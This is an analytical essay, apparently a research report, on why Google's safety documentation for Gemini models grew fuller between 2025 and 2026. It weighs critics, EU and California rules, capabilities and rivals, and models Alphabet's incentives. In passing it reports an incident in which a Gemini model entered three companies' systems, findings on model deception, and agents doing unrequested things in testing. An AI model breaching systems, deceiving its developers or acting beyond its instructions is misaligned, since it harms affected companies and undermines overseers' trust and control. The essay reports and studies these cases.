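Google's overall score rose by 0.32 between the first two editions, more than Anthropic's (0.03) or OpenAI's (0.21) but less than those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek (0.65) and Z.ai (0.50). Nobody attributes the Chinese developers' gains to pressure from British lawmakers, which makes it harder to attribute Google's to the criticism of 2025. The institute had also added indicators and changed the panel, so part of the rise probably comes from these changes.

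Another part may come from the institute's survey. Google did not answer the first one. OpenAI did, and the institute counted this in OpenAI's favour when ranking it second. The institute titled its press release *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Google answered the next survey, and the institute listed this as progress. Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Filling in a survey is an easy way to improve a grade, but outsiders learned something from it because the institute publishes the answers.

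Google's grade for information sharing fell from B to C in the same edition in which it started answering the institute's questions. The most likely reason is that the category had changed. It grew from six indicators to ten, and one of the additions was lobbying, which the first edition had counted under governance. The institute was telling Google to lobby less against state AI laws, so moving that indicator would have lowered Google's information-sharing grade and raised its governance grade. The governance grade did rise in that edition, so neither change is good evidence about Google's conduct.

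Grades for risk assessment allow a fairer comparison because they were based on the same six indicators throughout. Google rose two steps, from C− to C+, between the summers of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI, Meta and xAI each rose one step, and Anthropic, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not change. A stricter or more generous panel would affect every company, so it matters that Google gained more than the others. This is the best sign in any of the scorecards that Google's safety testing and reporting improved relative to its rivals'.

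This is still a modest sign. The institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade, which is why Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ even though a B− starts at 2.7. A two-step change in grade could therefore reflect a difference of as little as a third of a point. The institute also counts the survey answers as evidence in this area, so Google's grade may have risen partly because it described its outside testing to the institute.

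Google had reached C+ by the winter edition, but the institute stopped collecting evidence for that edition ten days before the release of Gemini 3 Pro, so the full framework report on that model cannot explain the rise. Google's grade did not go up afterwards, while Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in the same period. The reviewers may have become stricter, and the fuller report may have kept Google from falling too, but we cannot tell from the published grades.

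Google did worse in one area, safety frameworks, where its grade fell from C+ to C. Google had pledged in earlier versions of its framework to pause under certain conditions, and one reviewer wrote that it had effectively voided that pledge. The reviewers made similar complaints about Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google's framework committed the company to less than before, although Google had extended it to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company.

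Meta's overall score rose by 0.22 between the last two editions, the largest gain of any company, after it published more about its safety testing and answered the survey. Google's score fell by 0.07. The panel still rated Meta's practices much worse than Google's, but on this evidence Meta had recently changed more.

### Did Google follow the recommendations?

The institute also gives each company advice, and following that advice from one edition to the next says more about responsiveness than the grades do. In July 2025 it made four recommendations to Google:

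1. **Publish the full whistleblowing policy.** Google shared details of it in the next survey. A year later, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs.
2. **Publish test results for models without safety guardrails.** The 2026 edition lists tests on such versions by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but none by Google. Google did let outside testers use its models with the safety filters off.
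3. **Coordinate better between Google DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team.** In 2026 the reviewers still saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis says about AI risk and how Google behaves politically.
4. **Be more open about outside testing, and invest more in it.** Google made some progress here, mostly through the survey.

Google acted on parts of the advice but did not fully carry out any of the recommendations. It had never agreed to them and may have had good reasons to spend its effort elsewhere. But two of them, on outside testing and on test results, are close to what its other critics asked for.

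Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not mention outside testing, but the Future of Life Institute names Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as the model's outside testers. It reports that the longest continuous access before deployment was between two and three weeks. It also reports that Google's payments to the testers do not depend on what they find, and that Google has the final say over the summaries it publishes.

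Most of this would have fit in a paragraph of the model card, but readers again had to look outside Google's safety documents to find it. The entry still gives no dates and mentions no government institute.

### How other companies documented single releases

Google's handling of the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not unusual for the industry in 2025. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 23 days after releasing it, and Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first card. xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, six weeks after the model came out and nine days before the lawmakers' letter.

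OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model, and Google later used a similar argument for most of its Flash models. Google handled this better, because it at least published a card for each Flash model and stated which earlier results it relied on.

By 2026 the amount the companies published varied much more. The institute's evidence tables compare the documents for one leading model from each company and cite them by page, so the highest page number cited for a document gives its minimum length.

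| Model | Minimum pages | Severe risks covered, out of 5 | Outside testers named in the index | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 117 | 5 | 1 | C+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 70 | 4 | 8 | D+ |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 38 | 4 | 5 | C+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 8 | 5 | 3 | C+ |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 4 | 4 | 0 | D− |

The five risks are biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. The grades cover the company's whole risk assessment, including its bug bounty programme, not just the documents.

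Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card is much shorter than Anthropic's document, but the comparison is a little unfair. The card refers readers to a 25-page framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, which the institute used for much of its evidence. Even counting both documents, Google published far less than Anthropic or Meta, and the longer one was about an older model.

Length is a poor guide to quality, however. Meta got a D+ for a report of at least 70 pages, while OpenAI got a C+ for one that may be half as long. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's testing covered the broadest range of risks. Google and Anthropic received the same grade, though their reports differed enormously in length. Google covered manipulation, which OpenAI and Meta left out.

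Page counts also depend on layout and on where a company describes its methods. Putting that description in a separate paper makes the report shorter, which is sensible if the methods don't change. The essential results for a single risk can fit into a few lines.

A very short document is still a warning sign, because it can be too short to include the evidence. The reviewers rated Google's model cards as slightly less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives a conclusion about cyber attacks without the scores. OpenAI published how many challenges GPT-5.5 attempted in one of its cyber tests, and Anthropic gave success rates for Opus 4.7.

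Some of Google's other gaps are common to the whole industry. The reviewers complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that none of the nine had commissioned an independent check of its own safety tests. Meta told the institute that outside testers had finished before the company started using its model widely, while OpenAI said its outside testers had not. The institute lists the timing for Google and Anthropic as "not specified".

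Gemini 4 Argon came out too late for any of these scorecards. Its report is more than 90 pages long, similar in length to Anthropic's and Meta's, and more than ten times as long as Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

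## The order of events: did criticism cause the fuller reports?

Google's safety reports grew much longer in the 18 months between its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its report on Gemini 4 Argon. The timing alone doesn't show that criticism caused this. During those months, 60 UK lawmakers accused the company of breaking its promises, but new AI rules also took effect in the European Union and California, Google's models became more capable, and some of its rivals published long reports of their own.

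Any of these could explain the fuller reports, and so could plans Google had already made. Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Changes soon after complaints, on the points critics raised, even where no law applies |
| Legal duties | Changes around the dates when rules took effect, in the rules' vocabulary, with little beyond what they require |
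| Google's earlier plans | Documents that Google had announced before anyone complained, on a steady schedule |
| More dangerous capabilities | The most detail about the models closest to a critical capability level |
| Imitation of rivals | Changes after rivals make similar ones, including cuts when rivals cut |

### Spring 2025, before the new rules

Neither the European nor the Californian rules applied in the spring of 2025, so legal duties cannot directly explain what Google published then.

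The dates seem to support the view that criticism caused the fuller reports. Google published its first card on 16 April, after three weeks of complaints that there was none. Kevin Bankston's "meager" remark appeared in the press on 17 April, and the expanded card, with the first results for severe risks, followed on 28 April.

However, Google had said further results were coming before Bankston complained that they were missing. In the 16 April card, Google DeepMind promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Eleven days also seems too short to design and run the tests, have experts judge the answers about weapons and get everything approved, so most of that work was probably already under way. The complaints may have persuaded Google to publish sooner, or to put the results in the card rather than in a separate report.

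The promise is harder to interpret, because it came after the first round of criticism. Google may have made it to calm the critics, or may have been describing an existing plan. The card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, dated one day earlier, contains a similar promise, which suggests a general policy. But that card was four months late, and the consecutive dates on two overdue cards suggest that Google was clearing a backlog because people had noticed it.

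Google's earlier plans best explain the June technical report, which came out when Google had said it would. They explain the later documents much less well. By 9 May Google had removed the promise of regular reports from the card. It published its first separate framework report in November and the second nine months later, which does not suggest a regular schedule.

Rivals gave Google mixed examples. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI released a safety report with its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April, the same day as Google's first card. That week OpenAI also declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1 and removed persuasion from the risks it assesses before a release. Google published more, and in September it added harmful manipulation to its framework, although a company simply copying its rivals could have used those two OpenAI decisions as an excuse to publish less.

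### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer AI models in Europe. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. The Commission lists Google as a signatory.

On 30 July 2025, Google announced that it would sign the Code of Practice, but Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could harm Europe's competitiveness (Euronews, 2025). The AI Act's duties took effect three days later, on 2 August, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model, were not due to start until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

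*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties on safety. Yoshua Bengio, who had said in 2024 that the Seoul commitments would need regulation alongside them, was among the experts who led the drafting. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

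Before putting such a model on the market, a company must write a "Safety and Security Model Report". The company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and give all the test results needed to understand those risks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outsiders tested the model, the company must explain why that was allowed.

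This report goes to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. The office normally receives the full text by the time the model goes on the market, but it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

The code entitles the public to much less. Companies must publish a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They need not publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The code sets no deadline for the public version.

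The code can therefore explain why Google would write a detailed report on Gemini 3 Pro, but not why it published 25 pages. It may have made publication easier, since removing sensitive passages from an existing report takes less work than writing a new one. In that case, Google wrote the report because of the law but published so much of it for another reason, possibly criticism.

Google's return to summaries in 2026 fits the code better. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ran a full evaluation and published one table of results, which is about what a company would do if it had to give the details to a regulator and a summary to everyone else. Some Flash model cards rely on an earlier model's results, which resembles the code's exemption for similarly safe models.

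Google's reporting also changed around the start of enforcement. In July 2026, it relied mostly on an older model's results for Gemini 3.6 Flash. On 13 August, 11 days after enforcement was due to begin, it released Gemini 3.7 Flash with a new assessment. The timing may be a coincidence, because Gemini 3.7 Flash had also reached the alert threshold for weapons, which would be a good reason for a fuller report under any rules.

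Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with a model card on 1 August 2025, one day before the European duties applied. This is a small piece of evidence against the legal explanation, because Google published the card on time before it was legally required to, though it knew by then that the rules were coming.

The code also has incident rules that bear on Google's silence about the Gemini model that entered three companies' systems. A company must tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model's involvement led to "a serious cybersecurity breach". A breach that reportedly did no damage may not count as serious. Even if Google did report it, the public might not have known, because these reports go to the authorities.

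### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does more for the public. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, a threshold Google easily exceeds.

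When such a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report by the day of deployment. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. A model card that contains this information meets the requirement.

The law also defines deployment as a developer making a model available to a third party for use, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The UK lawmakers had asked for a definition based on public access. California's is broader, since a release to selected customers can count.

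California law thus imposed much of what the lawmakers had asked Google to adopt voluntarily: a definition of deployment, a deadline and some account of outside testing. It did not require developers to publish the testers' names or test dates.

The law affects how much credit Google should get for publishing on time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably large enough for the law to cover it. If so, Google had to publish safety information on the day it released the model in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence of a voluntary change, because Google released it with a model card six weeks before the law took effect. But the governor had signed the law seven weeks before that release, so Google might already have started preparing to comply.

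Google's documents do not perfectly match California's requirements. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card does not mention outside testing, although the law asks for a summary of it. Google may have published one elsewhere, or may not have considered the model a substantial modification. The Gemini 4 Argon card may have come late, since it is dated 13 days after Google gave the model to cyber defenders, although Google could have had a shorter card online from the start. These discrepancies do not prove that Google broke the law, but they make it harder to believe that its staff were simply working through a legal checklist.

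Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic harm, and on models that deceive their developer in ways that show a greater catastrophic risk. The Gemini incident probably fell outside this definition.

A developer can cover both the European code and the Californian law with one set of documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how, drawing mainly on the code and to a lesser extent on the law and existing company policies.

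### Shared vocabulary

If Google wrote its reports with the European code in mind, some of the code's language would probably appear in them. The framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out four months after the code, has a lot of it:

| Subject | European code, July 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine in a model | "capabilities, propensities, affordances" | "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" |
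| The overall process | "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes and measures" | "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes" |
| Whether to release | "systemic risk acceptance criteria" | "risk acceptance criteria" |
| Allowance for uncertainty | "safety margin" | "safety margin" |
| Strength of safeguards | "robust under adversarial pressure" | "robustness under adversarial pressure" |
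| Security of the model | "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" | "unauthorized access, releases and theft" |

The procedure is similar too. Under the code, a company lists the risks that could stem from its model, analyses their characteristics and then decides which are systemic. Google DeepMind describes the same steps in nearly the same words, except that it decides which risks are "severe" rather than systemic.

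Google usually uses the word "severe." It uses the European term, "systemic risk," only once in the report, in a passage on what it learned from outside testers. That sentence reads as if someone wrote it for the AI Office and left it in the public version.

Some of the matches are weak evidence on their own, because engineers and risk managers used "safety margin" and "risk acceptance criteria" long before anyone regulated AI. Google may also have influenced the code, since the drafters took input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI developers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). None of the phrases in the table appears in Google's card of 16 April 2025, but that card contained so little about severe risks that there were few places to use them.

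Six close matches in one report are still hard to explain by chance. Someone at Google very probably had the code in mind when writing the report. But Google might have published something even without the code.

The resemblance had grown by October 2026. The title of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) nearly matches the code's name for the document that companies must submit to the AI Office. An appendix to the code names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google organised the Argon report around the same four. A year earlier it had used five headings, including separate ones for AI research and misalignment, both of which the Argon report places under loss of control.

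### Changes that no law required

The best evidence that criticism had an influence would be a change that addressed a complaint and that no law required. Three changes are good candidates.

The clearest case is from August 2025, when Google named its outside testers after TIME asked about the lawmakers' letter. No law required Google to tell the public, then or later. Criticism almost certainly caused this disclosure, although Google gave only four names and one awkward fact about timing.

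Google also gave UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before its release, after admitting that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro late. British law did not require this. The European code calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but Google could have chosen others. The letter and the coverage of it probably contributed to Google's decision. But Nolan and Kahn report that Google had also given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, so it may have been returning to its previous practice. The British government was also working towards a closer partnership with Google DeepMind at the time.

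The third possible effect of criticism is the length of the public report on Gemini 3 Pro. The European code called for only a summary, and the California law was not yet in force. Critics had complained for months that Google published too little, and publishing 25 pages of results looks like a response to them.

But Google left out the testers' names and dates, the easiest of the lawmakers' demands to meet. The omission suggests that Google wrote the report more for regulators and technical readers than for the 60 lawmakers. General pressure from critics may have led Google to publish more, even if no one there was working from the lawmakers' letter.

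### Capabilities and rivals

More dangerous capabilities are a good explanation for the Argon report. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google initially withheld the model from the public. A company that thinks a model is too risky to release to everyone has an obvious reason to explain its safeguards at length before a wider release.

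This explanation doesn't fit the earlier models well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks, yet Google released it without a safety document. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, but Google published much less about it.

Imitation may also have contributed to the Argon report, because Anthropic and Meta had published reports of similar length earlier in 2026. Signing the European code evidently does not determine how much a company publishes. Meta had refused to sign it and is still not on the Commission's list, yet its report on Muse Spark is one of the longer ones. xAI signed the code's safety chapter, but its document on Grok 4.1 appears to be very short. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act itself, so this comparison tests only the effect of the code, not of European law as a whole.

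### Did criticism work through the law?

Criticism and law overlap as explanations, because critics can persuade legislators. In April 2025 Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that if AI companies kept failing to honour their promises, lawmakers would have to enforce clear transparency requirements. If the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro helped bring about those requirements, Google's legally required disclosures are partly a result of criticism.

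The dates rule out criticism of Google as the cause of the basic European requirements. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already "sharpened the reporting Commitments" in March 2025. Companies would have had to report to the AI Office even if Google had published a perfect model card that month. The dispute could have made it harder for companies to get the duties weakened before July, but that is speculation.

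It is more plausible that the criticism influenced California's bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, added the main publication duties in July 2025, three months after the complaints about Google. But an expert group convened by the governor had called for more transparency in June, and legislators also had recent examples of late, thin or missing reports from OpenAI and Meta, so Google's conduct was at most one example among several. The lawmakers' letter came later, on 29 August, and probably made no difference to the Californian bill.

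### How much weight each explanation bears

Google has not credited its critics for the fuller reports. It denied breaking its commitments, and it presented the extra information in the Gemini 3 Pro card as a help to developers. This is only weak evidence that the critics had no influence, because crediting them would have suggested that Google had broken its commitments.

The most likely explanation for spring 2025 is that Google already planned to publish its results and criticism made it publish sooner. From August 2025, legal duties are the strongest explanation. They account for the structure and vocabulary of the reports, the gap between full evaluations and short public summaries, and, from January 2026, publication on release day. Criticism was the main reason testers were named, and it probably contributed to UK AISI's earlier access and the length of the November report. Greater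 capabilities matter mainly for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Argon, and imitation is the explanation with the least support.

Google's internal documents could overturn this ranking. Dated drafts of the April 2025 card would show whether the section on severe risks existed before Bankston complained. According to that card, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions, so its minutes may record whether anyone raised the press coverage or, later, the lawmakers' letter.

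The report on Gemini 3 Pro that Google gave the AI Office in Brussels may be the most useful document for answering this question. If it is nearly identical to the public report, Google mostly published what the law had already made it write. If the two differ greatly, Google decided to prepare a substantial report for the public, and criticism becomes a more likely reason. The code also requires companies to record "how and why" they update their safety frameworks, so Google should have given the AI Office a written reason for its April 2026 revision.

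## Theory: what a diversified company's incentives predict

Google keeps its drafts and minutes private, but its parent company, Alphabet, has to publish its accounts, and these give some idea of what Google stood to lose from its critics. Alphabet is diversified, meaning that it earns money from several businesses. One could reasonably expect such a company to dismiss complaints about AI safety because they threaten so little of its income, or to be unusually careful because the same brand covers nearly everything it sells.

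### Where Alphabet's money comes from

Alphabet took in $127.6 billion between July and September 2026. The table combines figures from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) and Huamani's *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). The amounts for partner sites and subscriptions are differences between published totals.

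| Business | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising on Search and other Google services | $63.4 billion | 50% |
| Advertising on YouTube | $11.2 billion | 9% |
| Advertising on partner sites | about $7.5 billion | 6% |
| Subscriptions, app sales and devices | about $14.3 billion | 11% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 24% |
| Other Bets (experimental businesses) | $0.4 billion | under 1% |

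Alphabet does not report Gemini's revenue separately. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, a report required by American law, shows that the models earn money in several parts of the business. Consumers pay for the best models through Google One subscriptions, which Alphabet counts with YouTube subscriptions. Businesses pay through Google Cloud, either to build on the models or to use them in Workspace, Google's office software. According to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Alphabet does not disclose the Gemini app's revenue or the number of paying AI subscribers. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much of Alphabet's income depends on Gemini, let alone on Gemini's reputation for safety.

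Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue fell from 72% to 64% in a year, while Google Cloud's rose from 15% to 24%. An argument about Alphabet's incentives that was right when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore already be out of date.

### Dilution and spillover

The case for expecting a weak response is that Google could lose every customer who cares about AI safety documents and still keep most of its advertising income. Online advertising brought in more than 70% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, according to *Item 1A. Risk Factors* in its annual report. Search advertisers want people to see their ads and don't care whether Google published a model card on time.

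The stock market offers some support. Holloway (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved*, found no reaction in Alphabet's share price to the news that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. But Holloway wrote on a Saturday, the day after Google confirmed the incident, so investors had had at most one trading session to react. They had also seen three other developers survive similar news.

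Investors do react to other news. On 28 October 2026 Alphabet reported that Search revenue had grown by 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter. Its shares fell by more than 11% after hours, a loss of over $280 billion in market value (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Anyone at Google who wanted to delay a model until its safety documentation was ready would have had to argue against commercial concerns on that scale.

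Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, a rival. 凤凰网 reports that Alphabet's shares in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic produced a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third. If a customer leaves Gemini for Anthropic because Anthropic has a better reputation for safety, Google loses business, but Alphabet recovers a little of that loss through its stake.

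Some investors do ask about the subject. Alphabet's head of investor relations hosted a call for them, *Alphabet's AI Responsibility & Data Center Energy Strategy Call*, with a vice president responsible for trust and safety. Judging by its title, only part of the call was about AI responsibility.

The opposing argument is that damage to one product's reputation also hurts the company's other products, an effect called spillover. Google has put Gemini into Search, Cloud and Workspace, and Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI was changing "every part of our business". If Gemini became known as unsafe, a bank might hesitate to let it read employees' email, and Google could lose a Workspace contract as well as a chatbot user.

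*Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Birger Wernerfelt, 1988) mathematically models a company that sells a new product under an established name. Customers cannot judge the new product before buying it, and if it disappoints them, they also stop trusting the old one. The company is in effect offering its existing reputation as a guarantee, which makes sense only if it believes the new product is good. In this model, a larger existing business gives the company more reason to be careful, the opposite of what dilution suggests.

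Wernerfelt's paper is pure theory, but in *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products* (1990), Mary Sullivan found the effect in actual prices. After reports that the Audi 5000 accelerated without warning, demand also fell for other Audi models that had no such problem.

Spillover is probably weaker for safety documents than for cars. Drivers could understand the accusation against Audi, and it concerned their own safety. Few Gemini users will ever know whether Google tested a model for help with biological weapons, and ordinary users would notice no difference either way. A missing report hurts the brand only if journalists, business customers or governments take it as a sign of something worse.

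Business customers are the most likely to do so, and Google needs them more than it used to. Google Cloud's operating income was $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, Xinhua reports. That was 27% of Alphabet's operating income, up from roughly 12%. At the end of June, Cloud customers had signed contracts for $514 billion of future business. But much of that money is for computing power, and a company that rents Google's chips to run its own models has little reason to read Gemini's model card.

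### Lawyers, launch dates and the London laboratory

Google also has a legal reason for caution. In its second-quarter filing, Alphabet lists European, British and American laws on privacy, children's data and competition, and warns that even an "alleged failure" to comply with privacy laws could harm it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet has already paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android software and set aside $1 billion for two more fines, which Google is appealing.

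A company in this position has good reason to avoid written admissions. If Google wrote that it had released a model before finishing its tests, a regulator or a plaintiff could quote the sentence years later in an unrelated case. A test score carries less risk because it describes the model rather than a decision by Google's managers. Legal caution therefore predicts that Google would publish more results while continuing to deny fault. It also predicts silence about how the testing went, which fits both UK AISI's late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the May 2026 incident.

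Lawyers sometimes favour disclosure, though. American companies must warn investors about important risks, and shareholders can sue if they don't. According to Rijo, Alphabet warned in its October filing that Google's AI agents had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked for. Alphabet's lawyers evidently thought leaving this out was riskier than including it.

Pressure to release models quickly works against disclosure more directly. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 and more than a billion a year later, so it was gaining nearly a million a day. If a three-week wait for outside testers stopped that growth, Google would fall about 20 million users behind. This is an extreme estimate, since the previous model would stay available and most people would join later. But users do switch between chatbots. Rijo cites figures from Comscore, a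 research company, in which Gemini's share of American chatbot prompts rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%.

Google has still held some models back. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to trusted cyber defenders, as it had with Argon. Argon's consumer release was limited to paying subscribers. Google's managers can therefore resist the strong pressure to ship to hundreds of millions of people, at least when they are worried about a model's capability rather than a gap in its documentation.

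The last force comes from inside Google DeepMind, which employs many safety researchers, and researchers generally want to publish. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The laboratory's London offices also put its leaders close to UK AISI and the politicians who signed the letter, so ignoring them is awkward.

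A week after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Heikkilä and Morris (2025) reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A laboratory that is protecting its lead over competitors is less likely to insist on openness from the rest of Google.

Two reorganisations had also brought DeepMind closer to Google's products. Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other main AI group, in April 2023 and moved the Gemini app team into the combined laboratory in October 2024. Hassabis was then responsible for both the safety research and the product that needed to ship. This may have contributed to the late model card of 2025. The reorganisations cannot explain why Google published more promptly afterwards, because both came before the dispute. Another reorganisation would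 alter the incentives only if it changed who decides when a safety document is ready, or whether that person can delay a launch.

### What usually makes companies give in

These forces determine what a company would lose, but how critics apply pressure also matters. In "Private Politics" (2003), the Stanford economist David Baron uses the term for campaigns that try to change a company's behaviour directly instead of through the law. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), which he wrote with Daniel Diermeier, models these campaigns. Activists choose a company and make a demand, threatening harm if it refuses and offering a reward, such as public praise, if it agrees. The company compares the harm with what it would lose by giving in. Activists know this, so they have reason to choose a target that is likely to concede.

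The lawmakers' letter fits this model only loosely. Its demands were clear, and PauseAI chose Google partly because British politicians could reach it. But Google risked little more than embarrassment by refusing, because the signatories did not ask anyone to stop using Gemini or buying from Google Cloud, and ministers showed little interest in forcing the company to do anything.

Evidence on how companies respond comes mostly from consumer boycotts. Brayden King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, used newspaper reports to identify boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, then compared the boycotts that won concessions with those that didn't. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media coverage and when their sales or reputation were already declining.

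Google had some bad press in 2025, but its revenue was growing and its models were gaining on the competition. Based on King's findings, one would expect a limited response at best, and a stronger one if similar criticism came during a slump, for example if Search revenue began to shrink.

In *Keeping Up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 boycotts from the same years and counted the press releases in which each company advertised its good works. Companies issued more of these after a boycott was announced, and the increase was larger when the boycott attracted more coverage and when the company had a good reputation. They were trying to dilute the bad news with good news, which costs much less than changing what they do.

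Google's reply to TIME, which referred to "rigorous safety checks", roughly fits this pattern, but the framework report on Gemini 3 Pro does not, because it includes unflattering findings on deception.

Neither study closely matches this dispute. A boycott threatens sales, while an open letter mostly threatens reputation, so companies presumably find letters easier to ignore. The samples also leave out campaigns that the newspapers didn't cover, most of which probably failed.

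### A toy model

A simple calculation helps show which of these arguments matter most. Suppose that a company makes a concession to its critics when

p × s × V > k

Here V is the company's total value, s is the share of that value at stake in the dispute, p is the chance that the concession averts the loss, and k is what the concession costs. The numbers below are fictional, and amounts of money are in billions of dollars.

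| | Conglomerate | Focused AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of averting the loss (p) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of value at stake (s) | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Value of the company (V) | 3,000 | 500 |
| **Expected benefit (p × s × V)** | **0.06** | **0.5** |

The conglomerate could lose 0.01% of its $3 trillion value, or $300 million. A concession has a one in five chance of preventing this loss, so it is worth up to $60 million to the conglomerate. The lab is a sixth of the size but could lose 0.5% of its value, or $2.5 billion, so a concession with the same chance of success is worth up to $500 million to the lab.

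| Concession | Cost (k) | Conglomerate (benefit 0.06) | Focused lab (benefit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a model card on launch day | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Name the outside testers | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Delay the launch for outside tests | 0.3 | No | Yes |

The conglomerate makes the two concessions that burden it least and refuses the third, while the lab makes all three. This seems to explain why a diversified company would respond to criticism only in part.

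But diversification alone doesn't determine the result, which also depends on the share of the conglomerate's value at stake, and nobody can measure that share. If it rises from 0.0001 to 0.0006, the expected benefit becomes 0.36 and the conglomerate also delays the launch. The switch happens at 0.0005, or one part in two thousand of the company's value. A modest spillover into Cloud contracts would be enough to reach that level.

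The model also shows a weakness in the dilution argument. The benefit of conceding depends on s multiplied by V, the sum of money at stake, and having other businesses does not reduce that sum. Suppose the conglomerate sold the same AI products as the lab to the same customers and also stood to lose $2.5 billion. That would be only 0.08% of its value, but the benefit of conceding would again be 0.5, so it would make all three concessions.

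The dilution argument needs a further assumption, most plausibly that senior managers have limited attention. A $300 million problem might never reach the chief executive of a $3 trillion company, whereas the head of a small lab would hear about it the same day. A lab may also need its reputation for things like raising money from investors, while a conglomerate can fund itself out of profits. I put more weight on limited attention, because Google's first response looks more like an oversight that no senior manager had dealt with than a calculated refusal.

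### How the predictions compare with the record

The incentive model is most accurate in predicting that Google would publish model cards on launch day. Google had no card ready in March 2025, when it may not have expected complaints, and after the complaints came it began publishing cards on the day of release. Even the card for Gemini 4 Argon now appears to have been on time, since Rijo dates the general release to 13 October, the date on the card. But from 2026, Californian law probably required a report by release day anyway, so only the 2025 cards test the prediction.

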